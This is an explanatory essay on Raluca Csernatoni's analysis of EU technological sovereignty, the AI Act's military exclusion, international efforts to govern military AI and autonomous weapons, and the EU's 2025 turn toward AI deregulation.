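# Raluca Csernatoni on European AI power and the governance of military AI

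## Technological sovereignty and the EU's AI ambitions, 2021 to early 2024

Raluca Csernatoni is a fellow at Carnegie Europe, the Brussels centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. She works on European security and defence and on emerging technologies such as drones and AI. According to GESDA's profile *Raluca Csernatoni*, she also teaches at universities in Brussels and Vienna and leads a team in EU Cyber Direct, a project on the EU's cyber diplomacy. She writes both policy analysis, on whether the EU has the money and institutions to meet its declared goals, and critical scholarship, on the effects of the EU's favoured terms and who benefits from them. Most of her figures come from other people's reports.

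### Defence, the AI Act and the Brussels effect

EU member states command the armed forces and buy the weapons, and the EU treaty makes national security their sole responsibility. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has entered defence indirectly, through industrial policy and research budgets. In *The EU's Defense Ambitions* (2021), a working paper, Csernatoni traced this from security projects in the civilian research programmes, through small trial schemes, to the European Defence Fund, the EU programme that pays for joint defence research and development. She argued that defence companies and their associations sat in the expert groups that shaped early priorities, while civil society and many parliamentarians were largely absent. She called the result a European "defense technological and industrial complex", a deliberately polemical reference to the American military-industrial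 complex. A committee of member states still shapes the fund's yearly programme, but the paper gives less attention to the member states by design, so it may make the Commission and industry look more decisive than they were.

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, sorts systems into four levels according to the risk of their use, as the European Commission's *AI Act* page explains. The law bans nine practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images. High-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates borrowers, are legal but subject to strict obligations. Limited-risk systems mainly face transparency duties, and the law sets no rules for the rest. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, and grades them by capability. The Act entered into force on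 1 August 2024. Smuha points out in her *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that it is binding, whereas most other initiatives on AI consist of guidelines and recommendations.

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The legislators' reasons, given in *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), are that public international law is the better framework for the use of lethal force and that national security remains with the member states. The exclusion depends on how a system is used, so an army can use a civilian image-recognition system outside the Act. A police force that takes over a military system must make it comply. A company that markets one system for both civilian and military purposes must also comply, which matters because so much AI is dual-use.

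The AI Act's national security exclusion covers private contractors as well as ministries, but lawyers dispute its coverage of contractors. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou notes a 2020 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a national security exception covers only purely governmental activity. A future ruling could therefore narrow the AI Act's exclusion. Csernatoni discussed the exclusion in her later work on military AI.

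The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules abroad as firms and governments adapt to the EU's large market. A company that wants European customers has to follow European rules, and selling one product worldwide is often cheaper than making two versions. Governments elsewhere can then copy rules that their own exporters already obey. The standard example is the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. EU politicians hoped the AI Act would repeat its success.

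### From strategic autonomy to technological sovereignty

Csernatoni's *The EU's Rise as a Defense Technological Power* (August 2021) describes how the term "strategic autonomy" spread from defence into technology policy. The term, which has its roots in French strategic thinking, refers to the EU's ability to decide and act in security matters without depending on an outside power. From the 1990s it meant only that the EU should be able to run crisis-management missions of limited size, especially in its own neighbourhood, without the United States or NATO. The EU's Global Strategy of 2016 put the term on the official agenda. Ursula von der Leyen's Commission, which took office in 2019, then began to apply the idea to data, energy, space and new technologies. Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief, called strategic autonomy a "process of political survival" and wanted to extend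 it to other sectors. The pandemic added urgency by exposing how far Europe relied on distant suppliers.

This gave rise to the term "technological sovereignty", meaning the EU's ability to develop, control or reliably obtain the technologies it depends on. The idea is older than the term. Mawdsley, in *How the Past and the Future shaped the European Defence Fund*, traces European efforts to avoid technological dependence on the United States back to the 1960s, in industry and innovation as well as in defence. The von der Leyen Commission used the language more broadly and brought more policies under it.

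Csernatoni grouped those policies into four dimensions. Defence research and capability development is closest to the old meaning of autonomy, and its main instrument is the European Defence Fund. Civilian research and digitalisation includes programmes such as Horizon Europe and Digital Europe. In February 2021, a Commission action plan promised to link these with defence and space research so that inventions could pass between them. Csernatoni counted thirty-one uses of the word "synergies" in the plan's seventeen pages. Infrastructure and security of supply covers 5G networks, where the main concern was Chinese equipment, as well as submarine cables, raw materials and semiconductors. She expected Europe to take years to build cutting-edge chip capacity.

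The EU's existing edge was in regulation, thanks to the Brussels effect. Csernatoni argued that to lead in setting standards, the EU also had to become "a source of cutting-edge technology, not just regulation".

Csernatoni judged the EU's ambitions by its budget. The European Defence Fund for 2021 to 2027 was cut from a proposed €13 billion to about €8 billion. She suggested that some governments wanted a smaller EU budget overall, while others expected to pay in more than they would get back. The Commission had pledged up to 8 percent of the fund to disruptive technology, meaning risky research that could change how armies fight instead of improving what they already have. That came to at most €640 million over seven years, or roughly €90 million a year for the whole Union, and she doubted that it would buy much innovation.

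The share has stayed low. Clapp (2025), in *Defence and artificial intelligence*, a briefing for the European Parliament, put it at 4 to 8 percent a year, with a little over 5 percent in the first round of projects, but also recorded a €1.5 billion boost for digital and deep technology between 2024 and 2027. Lappas (2025), in *Adapting not emulating*, gave the same range and criticised the fund's design because only two of the 33 topics in the 2025 call were open, which left companies few opportunities to propose ideas that no government had requested.

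The 8 percent is an imperfect measure of European ambition, though. Projects under the fund's other headings also contain AI, as Clapp shows with examples from cyber defence and from vehicles that work alongside crewed ones. National governments also spend far more on military research than the fund does. And some Europeans would deliberately put disruptive technology second. *War economy vs European Silicon Valley?* (2025) describes two visions that have competed since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, one of industrial rearmament on a war footing and one of disruptive, dual-use technology. Someone who holds the war-economy view could consider a 5 percent share for speculative research about right.

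Csernatoni's academic work from the same period deals more with language than with money. In *The EU's hegemonic imaginaries* (2022), published in *European Security*, she treats "strategic autonomy" and "technological sovereignty" as floating signifiers, a term from discourse theory for words with no settled meaning that different groups try to define. She argues, roughly, that states have long kept the "high politics" of war and survival apart from the "lower" politics of industry and digital markets, and that EU officials move data or research policy into high politics when they describe it in the language of sovereignty. The policy then gains priority, the EU institutions gain room to act, and people come to picture Europe's technological future as a security matter. She calls such a shared picture an imaginary, and it is hegemonic when it shapes what everyone else can easily think.

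This is an interpretation, and it is hard to test. Documents can show that the vocabulary spread from defence to digital policy, but it is harder to show that it affected budgets or laws, because there is a simpler explanation. Chinese suppliers, an unreliable United States and a pandemic gave officials good reasons to worry about dependence, whatever they called it.

Csernatoni extended her argument to military AI in *Weaponizing Innovation?*, a paper published by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, in July 2023. She reviewed AI-related defence projects supported by the EU, from an early pilot on swarms of unmanned systems to work under the European Defence Fund. She found that the EU had no strategic vision for researching, developing and fielding military AI responsibly, and that without one the projects risked becoming "scattered pieces of an absent overarching intellectual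 puzzle". She also warned that building AI into defence across the EU legitimises a militaristic idea of innovation, which may not fit the "human-centric" AI that the EU promotes elsewhere.

In 2021, Csernatoni criticised the EU for not funding technological sovereignty, and by 2023 she also objected that the idea cast civilian innovation in military terms. These criticisms are consistent, since governments should fund the goals they adopt and also ask whether those goals are sound. In practice, however, they conflict whenever more money for defence AI would strengthen the view of innovation she distrusts.

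### Narratives of power and disruption

Both concerns return in *Charting the Geopolitics and European Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a long Carnegie paper published in March 2024. Csernatoni organised it around "technopolitics", her term for how AI shapes and is shaped by power, narratives, norms and economic interests. She argues that AI is never just a technical product, because the people who fund, build and deploy it put their own interests and values into it, and that a small number of governments and companies make most of the decisions.

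She then examined two kinds of stories about AI. In narratives of power, AI determines which states rise and fall, so every government has to race for it. In narratives of disruption, AI brings a radical break that nobody can prevent, ending in either prosperity or catastrophe. Both make one future look inevitable, and leaders who believe this stop looking for alternatives. She therefore asks whom each story serves, and one answer is technology companies. She cites reporting that Palantir, Microsoft, Google and others supplied Ukraine's armed forces and that the war became a testing ground for their products. She also notes that industry produced thirty-two major machine-learning models in 2022, while academia produced three.

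EU institutions tell these stories too. In her 2023 State of the Union address, von der Leyen quoted a warning that AI could cause human extinction and also called the technology "accessible, powerful and adaptable" for civilian and military use.

As for the EU's own story, of sovereignty and world leadership in AI, Csernatoni again held it against the money. Her numbers are now history, but they explain the tone of the paper:

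- Private investment in AI in 2022 came to $47.4 billion in the United States and $13.4 billion in China, according to Stanford University's AI Index.
- The EU invested between €13 billion and €16 billion in AI in 2020, by the estimate of the Commission's monitoring service, AI Watch. Growth had slowed to about 24 percent, from about 47 percent the year before. The United States spent nearly twice as much, and 2.7 times as much per person.
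- From 2015 to 2022 the United States drew 40 percent of the world's AI funding from sources such as venture capital and private equity, Asia 32 percent and Europe 12 percent.

These series measure different things, so their figures can't be meaningfully subtracted from one another, but they all support the same conclusion. The EU aimed to invest €20 billion a year by 2030. Even at the slower growth of 2020, it would have reached that level in about two years, which suggests that the target was low. Csernatoni concluded that there was "little evidence" that the EU could achieve technological sovereignty and global leadership in AI, given its lack of large technology firms and investment.

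Her argument about the arms race does not depend on these figures. She wrote that who is winning is not the key issue, because the belief that there is a race can do the damage by itself. Governments and companies that think a rival is close behind have a reason to skimp on safety research. Politicians who fear that China will catch up have a reason to oppose any rule that slows their own side down. States that see each other as racers will find it harder to agree on common rules, and each side takes all these reactions by the other as proof that the race is real.

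The logic is sound as far as it goes, but Csernatoni does not document a case in which fear of a rival led a laboratory to drop a safeguard. She also notes that American and Chinese researchers quadrupled their joint work on AI between 2010 and 2021, though the pace has since slowed. That fits badly with the image of two sealed camps. It is harder to say what a single government should do if its rivals really are racing, since changing its own perception will not change theirs. Csernatoni proposes a détente, which she admits looked improbable. The language in Brussels has, if anything, hardened since. In an April 2025 briefing, Clapp treats a "global AI arms race" as an established fact and gives it a chapter heading.

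### A crowded field of rules

By early 2024 the EU was one of many rule-makers for AI. Csernatoni lists principles from the OECD and UNESCO, a G7 code of conduct for AI developers, the Bletchley Declaration from the British safety summit of November 2023, a new UN advisory body, a draft convention of the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation separate from the EU), an American executive order, Chinese measures on generative AI, and big technology companies' own principles. Scholars of international relations call such a set of overlapping institutions and norms a regime complex. It lets governments and companies choose between forums with conflicting aims. In the Council of Europe talks, for instance, the Commission was reportedly preparing to resist an American-led attempt to exempt private companies, but it wanted military systems kept out of the convention, in line with the AI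 Act.

Csernatoni doubted that the AI Act alone would set a world standard. Other powers were catching up with the EU in regulatory capacity. The member states disagreed among themselves, with France holding out longest for fear of burdening companies such as Mistral AI. Technology was already changing faster than the legislation. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had not explicitly addressed generative AI, which dominated the debate by 2023. Enforcement would fall partly to a new AI Office that looked short of resources. Csernatoni accepted that some provisions might well influence global markets, but she thought Europe could not produce a comprehensive international standard by itself.

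Her cautious forecast rests on judgement. She did not compare foreign laws with the EU's draft or examine how companies planned to comply, and in March 2024 the Act still awaited formal adoption. One of her supporting reasons, the shortage of European AI companies, is also weaker than it looks. The Brussels effect depends on the size of the European market, and the EU exported its privacy rules without having a Google or a Facebook of its own. The shortage therefore matters much more for sovereignty than for regulatory reach, unless foreign companies decide they can withhold products from Europe or build a separate version for it.

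The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 and postponed its high-risk rules. They will now apply from December 2027 and August 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). Nobody can observe the rules' full influence on the rest of the world until companies have to follow them.

### Extinction risk as a narrative

The most contestable part of the 2024 paper concerns the danger that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Csernatoni classes this danger among narratives of disruption. She writes of "fears and superstitions" about superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human abilities, and cites her Carnegie colleague Matt O'Shaughnessy, who argued that hype about superintelligence could distract governments from more pressing harms and skew policy towards the interests of powerful actors. She recommends collecting "more concrete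 evidence" for the underlying claim and asking where the story comes from and whom it serves. Elsewhere she calls it imperative to debunk the prevailing narratives "whether they are true or false".

That last phrase is a problem because debunking a claim means showing that it is false or inflated, which is impossible if the claim is true. She is right if she means only that stories about the future affect budgets and laws even when they are accurate, so it is worth knowing who promotes them and why. But knowing who benefits from a claim is not enough to decide whether to believe it. AI companies that warned of catastrophe in 2023 may have gained prestige or hoped for rules that would burden smaller rivals, while companies that dismiss the danger also stand to gain, because they escape regulation.

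By contrast, evidence could settle O'Shaughnessy's claim about distraction, and the AI Act counts somewhat against it. Legislators addressed exam scoring and credit ratings in the same law that requires adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models.

Csernatoni also relies on the danger she wants to demystify. She says that cutting corners on safety "could be disastrously risky", describes AI as a technology people do not yet fully understand or control, and thinks a détente may be crucial to humanity's long-term safety. None of this makes sense if the fear of losing control is mainly a story that suits the powerful, and her case against the arms race is strongest if the risk is real.

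The most advanced system Csernatoni discussed was GPT-4, which a team at Microsoft had credited with "sparks" of general intelligence. AI capabilities have advanced greatly since she wrote, and machines that outperform people at most intellectual work are now much harder to describe as science fiction. The likelihood of extinction depends on whether people can keep such systems under control, so greater capability alone does not prove that extinction is likely. Finding out requires testing the systems and their safeguards, which would provide the concrete evidence she asked for.

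## Rules for military AI, 2024 to 2025

Csernatoni (2024) published *Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield* two weeks before the AI Act entered into force. She argues that armies use AI for far more than weapons that choose their own targets, but that no comprehensive international regime covers these uses and the AI Act excludes them. Because national governments cannot govern them well alone, she argues, the EU should lead a coalition for common rules.

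### The case for common rules

Most of the UN debate on military AI had dealt with lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Csernatoni thought this focus was too narrow. Armies also use AI for logistics, training, forecasting, surveillance and advice to commanders. Mistakes by a program that ranks possible targets for an officer can also kill people, but a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover the program because it does not attack targets itself.

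Csernatoni worried less about a future "Oppenheimer moment" than about mission creep, in which civilian AI drifts into military use. Her evidence consists of reported events, such as the work of Palantir and Clearview AI in Ukraine and OpenAI's decision in January 2024 to drop its general ban on military uses. These events show that companies can change course quickly and on their own authority, but not how often this happens or how much harm it does.

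Governments usually say that defence is their own business, and Csernatoni concedes that security and defence are not EU competencies. She still argues that national control is not enough, because the effects of military AI cross borders and the European Defence Fund shows that member states can cooperate on sensitive defence matters. The cross-border effects are a good reason for coordination, though NATO or the UN could also provide it. The fund is weaker evidence, because governments that share out research money all hope to gain something, whereas a common rule on military AI would require each of them to give up some freedom in wartime.

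The 2021 regulation that established the European Defence Fund bars it from funding lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over strikes on people. Member states have therefore accepted one common limit, though only on what they develop with EU money.

Csernatoni thinks nuclear arms control, the obvious model for an AI treaty, transfers poorly to software. OpenAI had proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear activities, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea. But unlike a nuclear weapon, an AI model is easy to copy and pass on. The same model can serve civilian and military purposes, so it is hard to say what an inspector should look for. The technology also changes quickly. Rival powers would find it harder to agree on limits because, in her view, the risks of AI were still speculative, while the effects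 of an atomic bomb are well known.

These objections apply less to hardware. Advanced chips are physical goods that few companies can make, and she notes that American export restrictions on them have drawn comparisons with nuclear non-proliferation. Such restrictions can slow the training of new models, but they do little to control a trained model that somebody has already copied.

Some governments argue that no new rules are needed because international humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war, already applies. It requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, whatever tools they use. Rosen (2024) reports in *How to Make Military AI Governance More Robust* that the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia have all called this law sufficient for autonomous weapons. She largely agrees, since AI does not change states' legal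 obligations.

But Rosen also finds gaps, mostly in military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons. Csernatoni wanted these uses to get more attention. States have to review new weapons for legality, but software that only advises a commander may escape review. Humanitarian law is poorly suited to intelligence work that feeds into strikes, and to uses of AI outside armed conflict. Outsiders can rarely verify a breach, because many weapons can switch between modes with and without AI.

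Rosen expects more from policy guidance and codes of conduct than from a treaty. New rules in any legal form would be worthwhile only if they were more specific than the existing ones. The duty to spare civilians, for example, does not specify how long an officer must examine a machine's suggestion or how much testing an army must do.

### Meaningful human control

Many proposed rules for military AI rest on meaningful human control, a disputed standard under which a person must have real understanding and power over a decision to use force. Csernatoni wants an EU strategy to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons based on this standard, but she also reports that the systems are so fast, complex and opaque that human control over them can become meaningless.

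In her essay for *Myth, Power, and Agency* (2025), a collection by Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues, Ingvild Bode explains why a human "in the loop", who has to authorise an attack, may not be a reliable safeguard. This person often has little time, depends on data that lacks context, and may trust the machine's output too readily, a tendency called automation bias. Skills also fade when people stop using them. Bode therefore prefers the term "human agency", meaning what people can still do when they make decisions with a machine. For example, an operator who is supposed to be accountable for a strike needs the authority, information and time to refuse it.

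On this view control comes in degrees, and a treaty would have to specify how much is enough. The draft under discussion in Geneva in March 2026 called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", as ThePrint reported. One government could read this as requiring a person to approve every strike, and another as requiring a commander to decide where and when a weapon may search for targets. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a November statement, the International Committee of the Red Cross still uses the older phrase, urging states to preserve meaningful human control. Vague wording helps governments with very different armies sign the same text, but it also lets them sign without changing anything.

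### Three initiatives and their fate

Csernatoni assessed three attempts in 2023 at common rules. In February, the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) with South Korea. On the summit's last day, the United States launched its own Political Declaration on military AI and autonomy. In December, UN member states voted for a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons.

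| Initiative | Members | Scope | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM | Governments, companies, researchers and civil society | Military AI in general | Voluntary principles |
| US declaration | Over 50 states by August 2024, but not China, Russia or Israel | Military AI in general, within military organisations only | Political pledge |
| UN resolution | Open to all UN member states | Mainly autonomous weapons | Recommendation, in a forum that could lead to a treaty |

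Csernatoni found all three initiatives too abstract and too weak to add up to a global regime. She saw the American declaration as a top-down response to China and considered REAIM less politicised. Rosen criticised the declaration's scope, because a pledge about "military organizations" does not cover the CIA, even when it uses AI to find targets. The broad initiatives achieved their breadth partly because they were not binding.

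By late 2026 none of these initiatives had produced binding rules. REAIM's second summit, in South Korea in September 2024, adopted a Blueprint for Action with principles such as compliance with international law and safeguards against malfunction. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, the United States and China refused to sign even a non-binding declaration, according to Pearson's *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*.

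REAIM may have had more effect inside national ministries. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* summarises five regional consultations from 2025, in which states reported new AI strategies and better practice in procurement and legal review. These are governments' accounts of their own progress. Many governments also said they would rather deliberate with other states at the UN.

The United States no longer supports its own declaration. The Biden administration led the early talks on military AI, but the Trump administration has since "torpedoed" such efforts, to use a word that Pearson quotes.

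The UN General Assembly has widened its attention from autonomous weapons to military AI as a whole, with a further non-binding resolution that Pearson describes. This is close to the agenda Csernatoni wanted. Countries are trying to write binding law through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In 2023 the parties asked an expert group to formulate elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a draft from session to session. In September 2025, 42 countries called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 supported it, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The chair told a UN committee that the group had adopted its final report by consensus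 on 4 September 2026.

Guterres had called for a treaty by 2026 that would ban autonomous weapons operating without human control and regulate the rest. In March, the group's chair already expected states to miss that deadline, ThePrint reported. In August, Guterres and the president of the Red Cross repeated their appeal "with even greater urgency", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. The outcome then depended on the CCW's review conference in November. Seven countries, including Austria, Belgium and Ireland, proposed negotiations. Midway through the week, campaigners counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

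*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the drafts changed over the last days. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that advocates such rules, and relies partly on what delegates told him. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. To win over Russia and the United States, its supporters weakened this to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements", and later removed the reference to binding force. At 2:00 a.m. on 21 November the text still contained the word "negotiate" and a mention of prohibitions and restrictions, but by 3:30 a.m., after Russian objections, it contained neither.

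The states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief calls this a significant achievement but grants that the glass may be half empty. The report describes Guterres's deadline as one for launching negotiations, a lower bar than finishing a treaty, and states did neither in time.

### What the EU can lead with

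Common rules may achieve little if the strongest military powers stay out, and Pearson asks whether they would have any effect in practice. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to pursue rules outside the CCW. Governments did this with the 1997 landmine ban, which the United States, Russia and China never signed. But ThePrint notes that European states have recently begun to leave that treaty over Russian threats. A coalition of willing states can agree on common tests and on common terms for buying weapons, though it has more trouble keeping its members when a hostile neighbour accepts no limits.

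Csernatoni considers the EU "uniquely placed" to lead because of the AI Act. So far, though, member states have provided the European leadership. The Netherlands chaired the expert group, Spain hosted the latest REAIM summit, and three of the seven countries that proposed negotiations belong to the EU. The EU itself attends the CCW as an observer. Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) reports that, before the November conference, diplomats expected Russia to contest even the practice of letting observers speak.

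The AI Act gives the EU less leverage over military AI than she claims. The Brussels effect works because the EU can shut a product out of its market. It can do this to software that sorts job applications, but the Act gives it no power to keep a targeting system out of a member state's army, let alone a foreign one. The Act can still contribute a method of sorting uses by risk and some experience with testing and documentation. Some of that experience will reach armies anyway, through companies that sell the same system to civilian and military customers. All this may help the EU persuade other governments.

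The exclusion also makes persuasion harder, since any government the EU tries to persuade can reply that Europeans exempted their own armies first. In *The EU's AI Power Play* (2025), Csernatoni describes the exemptions as partly a concession to member states, which demand freedom to use AI for security and defence, and asks how the EU can then credibly champion human-centric AI abroad. Defenders of the exclusion can fairly answer that rules on lethal force belong in the law of war, but they are then obliged to support adequate rules there, which Csernatoni called for in 2024.

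### A framework for dual-use AI

Csernatoni's most practical proposal is an EU framework for dual-use and military AI. In 2024 she outlined it only briefly, as a guide for armies and defence companies modelled on the AI Act's risk tiers. In May 2025 she added that the framework should define licensing regimes as well as risk tiers, and set common criteria for classifying AI systems with potential military or security uses. It should also harmonise export controls and end-use screening, which checks who will use a product and for what.

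The additions give the proposal a stronger legal basis, because the EU has authority over trade but little over armies. A 2021 regulation already controls exports of listed dual-use goods, although national authorities grant the licences and may judge similar cases differently.

Csernatoni sets no thresholds and names no enforcer, so this example is only an illustration. Suppose a Portuguese company sells a model that recognises vehicles in traffic footage, and a Polish drone maker wants to buy it. The AI Act currently covers the traffic product but not a purely military version.

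Under the new framework, an authority would first classify the model, perhaps by asking whether it works on aerial images, runs on a small onboard chip and can easily learn new categories. If so, every member state would treat it as dual-use, whatever the seller calls it. The risk tier would depend on the intended use. Mapping blocked roads would rank low, and suggesting targets to an operator would rank high. Attacking without further human action would fall under the prohibition Csernatoni wanted in 2024.

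If the drone maker wanted target suggestions, the Portuguese company would need a licence, and the authority could demand test results for smoke, snow and camouflage, a log of every suggestion, and a new review if anyone retrained the model. If the drone maker later found a customer outside the EU, Warsaw would apply the same export rules as Lisbon, so neither company could gain by moving the deal to a more lenient country. End-use screening would cover the customer's conduct in past wars and the risk that it would resell the drones.

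Companies and governments could avoid such a licensing scheme in several ways. Because a model is a file, a foreign customer can retrain it on pictures of tanks or people without telling anyone. A drone maker can download a free model, which leaves no sale for an authority to license. If the buyer is a member state's own army, its government can invoke national security. Licensing would therefore mainly bind established companies that need a good reputation and repeat customers. It would also add costs for start-ups, the source of what Csernatoni calls Europe's most dynamic military innovations.

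### War as a laboratory

A licence is also designed for a product that is more or less finished when a company sells it. In Ukraine, companies and soldiers have been developing products during the fighting. This practice is a main subject of a collection by Csernatoni and colleagues, published in the journal *Minds and Machines* in August 2025, which grew out of a 2024 seminar in The Hague. Csernatoni wrote the introduction with Dennis Broeders and Lise Andersen, and the other contributors' essays appeared under their own names.

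The introduction describes war zones as "living laboratories", in which armies and companies measure the success of new technology in real violence. The three authors argue that the more armies and companies push for rapid prototypes and constant adaptation, the longer they postpone the moral and political reckoning. Drawing on the French theorist Paul Virilio's idea that inventing the ship also meant inventing the shipwreck, they treat accidents as part of military AI from the start.

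They also try to explain why military AI seems inevitable. Companies, investors and governments describe progress as unstoppable, and images of sleek, precise machines hide the brutality of war. The introduction calls the inevitability of AI-driven militarism a self-fulfilling prophecy. This view extends Csernatoni's earlier argument about the arms race.

The introduction does not test this claim against other explanations. One simple alternative is that Ukraine tries out drones at the front because Russia invaded it, and its soldiers would need them whatever investors said. Myth more plausibly influences countries at peace, where armies have time to choose but still hurry to copy this method.

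Marijn Hoijtink's essay develops the laboratory thesis. She quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, on his mission to make the country "the world's tech R&D lab". She argues that military experimentation is largely immune to criticism, because its supporters can treat every failure as a lesson for the next experiment.

Csernatoni's own essay uses the term "AI Empire", after the theorists Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri, for an order in which technology companies hold power through their control of data, computing and infrastructure. She argues that older defence companies mainly served the strategies of states, whereas the technology giants have geopolitical influence of their own. She also leaves open the possibility that they are just an extension of American power. The answer makes a considerable difference to European rules, because the EU could bargain with the companies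 if they are independent but would otherwise have to deal with the US government.

Elke Schwarz argues that talking about AI in the religious language of salvation and doom gives authority to the executives who claim to know the future. Jon Lindsay draws on the *Iliad* to argue that AI makes human judgement more important in war, and that the worst horrors will come from the passions of the people who wield the weapons. If he is right, keeping a human in control is necessary but does not guarantee restraint.

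Hoijtink also observes that experimentation makes it harder to separate developing a weapon from using it. This is a practical problem for legal reviews of weapons and for Csernatoni's licences. If engineers change a drone's software from one week to the next, the drone may no longer be running the version that an authority approved.

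## The case against deregulating AI in the EU, 2025

While Csernatoni was calling for new rules on military and dual-use AI, the EU began to loosen its rules on civilian AI. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on Europe's competitiveness. He warned that the EU had largely missed the digital revolution, and partly blamed inconsistent and restrictive regulation. Donald Trump won the American presidential election that November, and at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 his vice president, JD Vance, warned Europeans against "excessive regulation". That month the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm involving AI. It also began to issue "omnibus" packages, which simplify several existing laws at once.

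In *Can the EU Achieve Its Tech Ambitions?* (2025), an interview with her Carnegie colleague Sinan Ülgen, Csernatoni called the withdrawal an attempt to placate industry and the Trump administration. The dates only partly support this. According to the Council of the EU's 2026 press release *Artificial Intelligence*, national leaders asked for action on the Draghi report in October 2024, before Trump's election, and called for a "simplification revolution" on 8 November, three days after it. European governments had already started the turn toward simplification, though American pressure may have strengthened it.

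Csernatoni first responded in *Europe's Wake-Up Call for Tech Leadership* (December 2024). She argued that dependence on American chips, cloud services and AI is a security risk, so the EU needs its own industrial platforms. She did not want the EU to copy the American model, which she blamed for disinformation, social division and job insecurity. She also thought strict rules could be a competitive advantage because high standards can attract companies that value compliance, though she named no company that had moved to Europe for this reason.

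### Why Europe lags

Csernatoni made the full case in *The EU's AI Power Play* in May 2025. She argues that Europe lags in AI mainly because capital is scarce, the market is split along national lines, and companies depend on foreign infrastructure. In her view, cutting rules would solve none of these problems and would weaken both citizens' protection and the EU's influence abroad, including the Brussels effect.

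Most of her evidence for the lag comes from the Draghi report. In 2023 the EU attracted $8 billion of venture capital for AI, compared with $68 billion in the United States and $15 billion in China. Only 11 percent of EU firms used AI, against a target of 75 percent by 2030. The United States produced 73 percent of the foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) released since 2017, and China produced 15 percent. Csernatoni also reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft held nearly 70 percent of the European cloud computing market, while the largest European provider held 2 percent.

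Some of these numbers are out of date. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20 percent of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. Wider use does not make Europe more independent, though, because a firm that signs up for an American chatbot raises the adoption figure while making Europe more dependent on American technology.

The figures show that Europe lags, but not why. Strict rules could cause a shortage of venture capital by driving investors away from Europe. The timing supports Csernatoni's case, although she does not use this argument. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, so it can hardly explain a gap in investment in 2023, unless investors were already worried about the draft. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, could explain more of the gap.

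Anu Bradford, the scholar of the Brussels effect, also thinks light regulation does not explain American dominance. The legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier summarises her argument in Verfassungsblog's *The De-Regulatory Turn of the EU Commission* (2025). Bradford points to Europe's fragmented market, its capital markets, its bankruptcy rules, its aversion to risk and its lack of a proactive immigration policy. Several of these are matters of law, however. Regulation does burden a founder who faces 27 national insolvency regimes, and one common rule would help. Csernatoni objects to cutting rules that protect people, not to simplification of this kind.

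Foreign infrastructure fits less well on Csernatoni's list of causes of slow growth. A start-up in Tallinn can rent the same American servers as one in Texas, and may grow faster by doing so. The provider or its government could one day cut off the service, which is a good reason to want technological sovereignty but does not explain slow growth. In December 2024, Csernatoni summarised Draghi's reasons for the lag as low private funding, fragmented markets and "regulatory burdens". In the May paper, she names foreign infrastructure as the third main obstacle in place of regulatory burdens.

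### Compliance costs, data and reputation

Critics give regulation a larger share of the blame. Nicoletta Rangone, a professor of administrative law, collects their arguments in *The Paradoxes of the European Union's AI Regulation*, published in The Regulatory Review. The Commission had little money to support innovation on a large scale, so it regulated instead. The AI Act is very long, and critics also see overregulation in the non-binding guidelines, codes of practice and technical standards that accompany it. The Act's risk categories predate generative AI, and new technology can overtake a law before it applies.

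Csernatoni replies that the Act places heavy duties only on high-risk uses and leaves most systems alone. Ruschemeier puts the cost of the rules for large models at no more than 1.34 percent of total development costs. That is a small burden for a company that spends hundreds of millions on a model. But the figure is of little use for judging the burden on a ten-person company with no legal department that sells software for sorting job applications, which is a high-risk use.

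Many technology firms and researchers also say that the GDPR keeps Europeans from assembling the large datasets that AI models need. Csernatoni thinks they overstate the problem. She argues that strict rules create trust, and that people share better data with companies they trust. She adds that the rules can push firms to excel at techniques such as federated learning, which trains a model on data without moving the data. She does not measure either effect. The GDPR also applies to American companies when they handle Europeans' data, so the burden doesn't fall only on European firms, although large companies can more easily pay for lawyers.

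Csernatoni's most awkward concession is that Europe's reputation for strict rules, "whether justified or not", deters founders and investors before they begin, and that some start-ups choose safer projects or leave. If this is true, regulation contributes to the shortage of capital that she treats as a separate and more serious cause.

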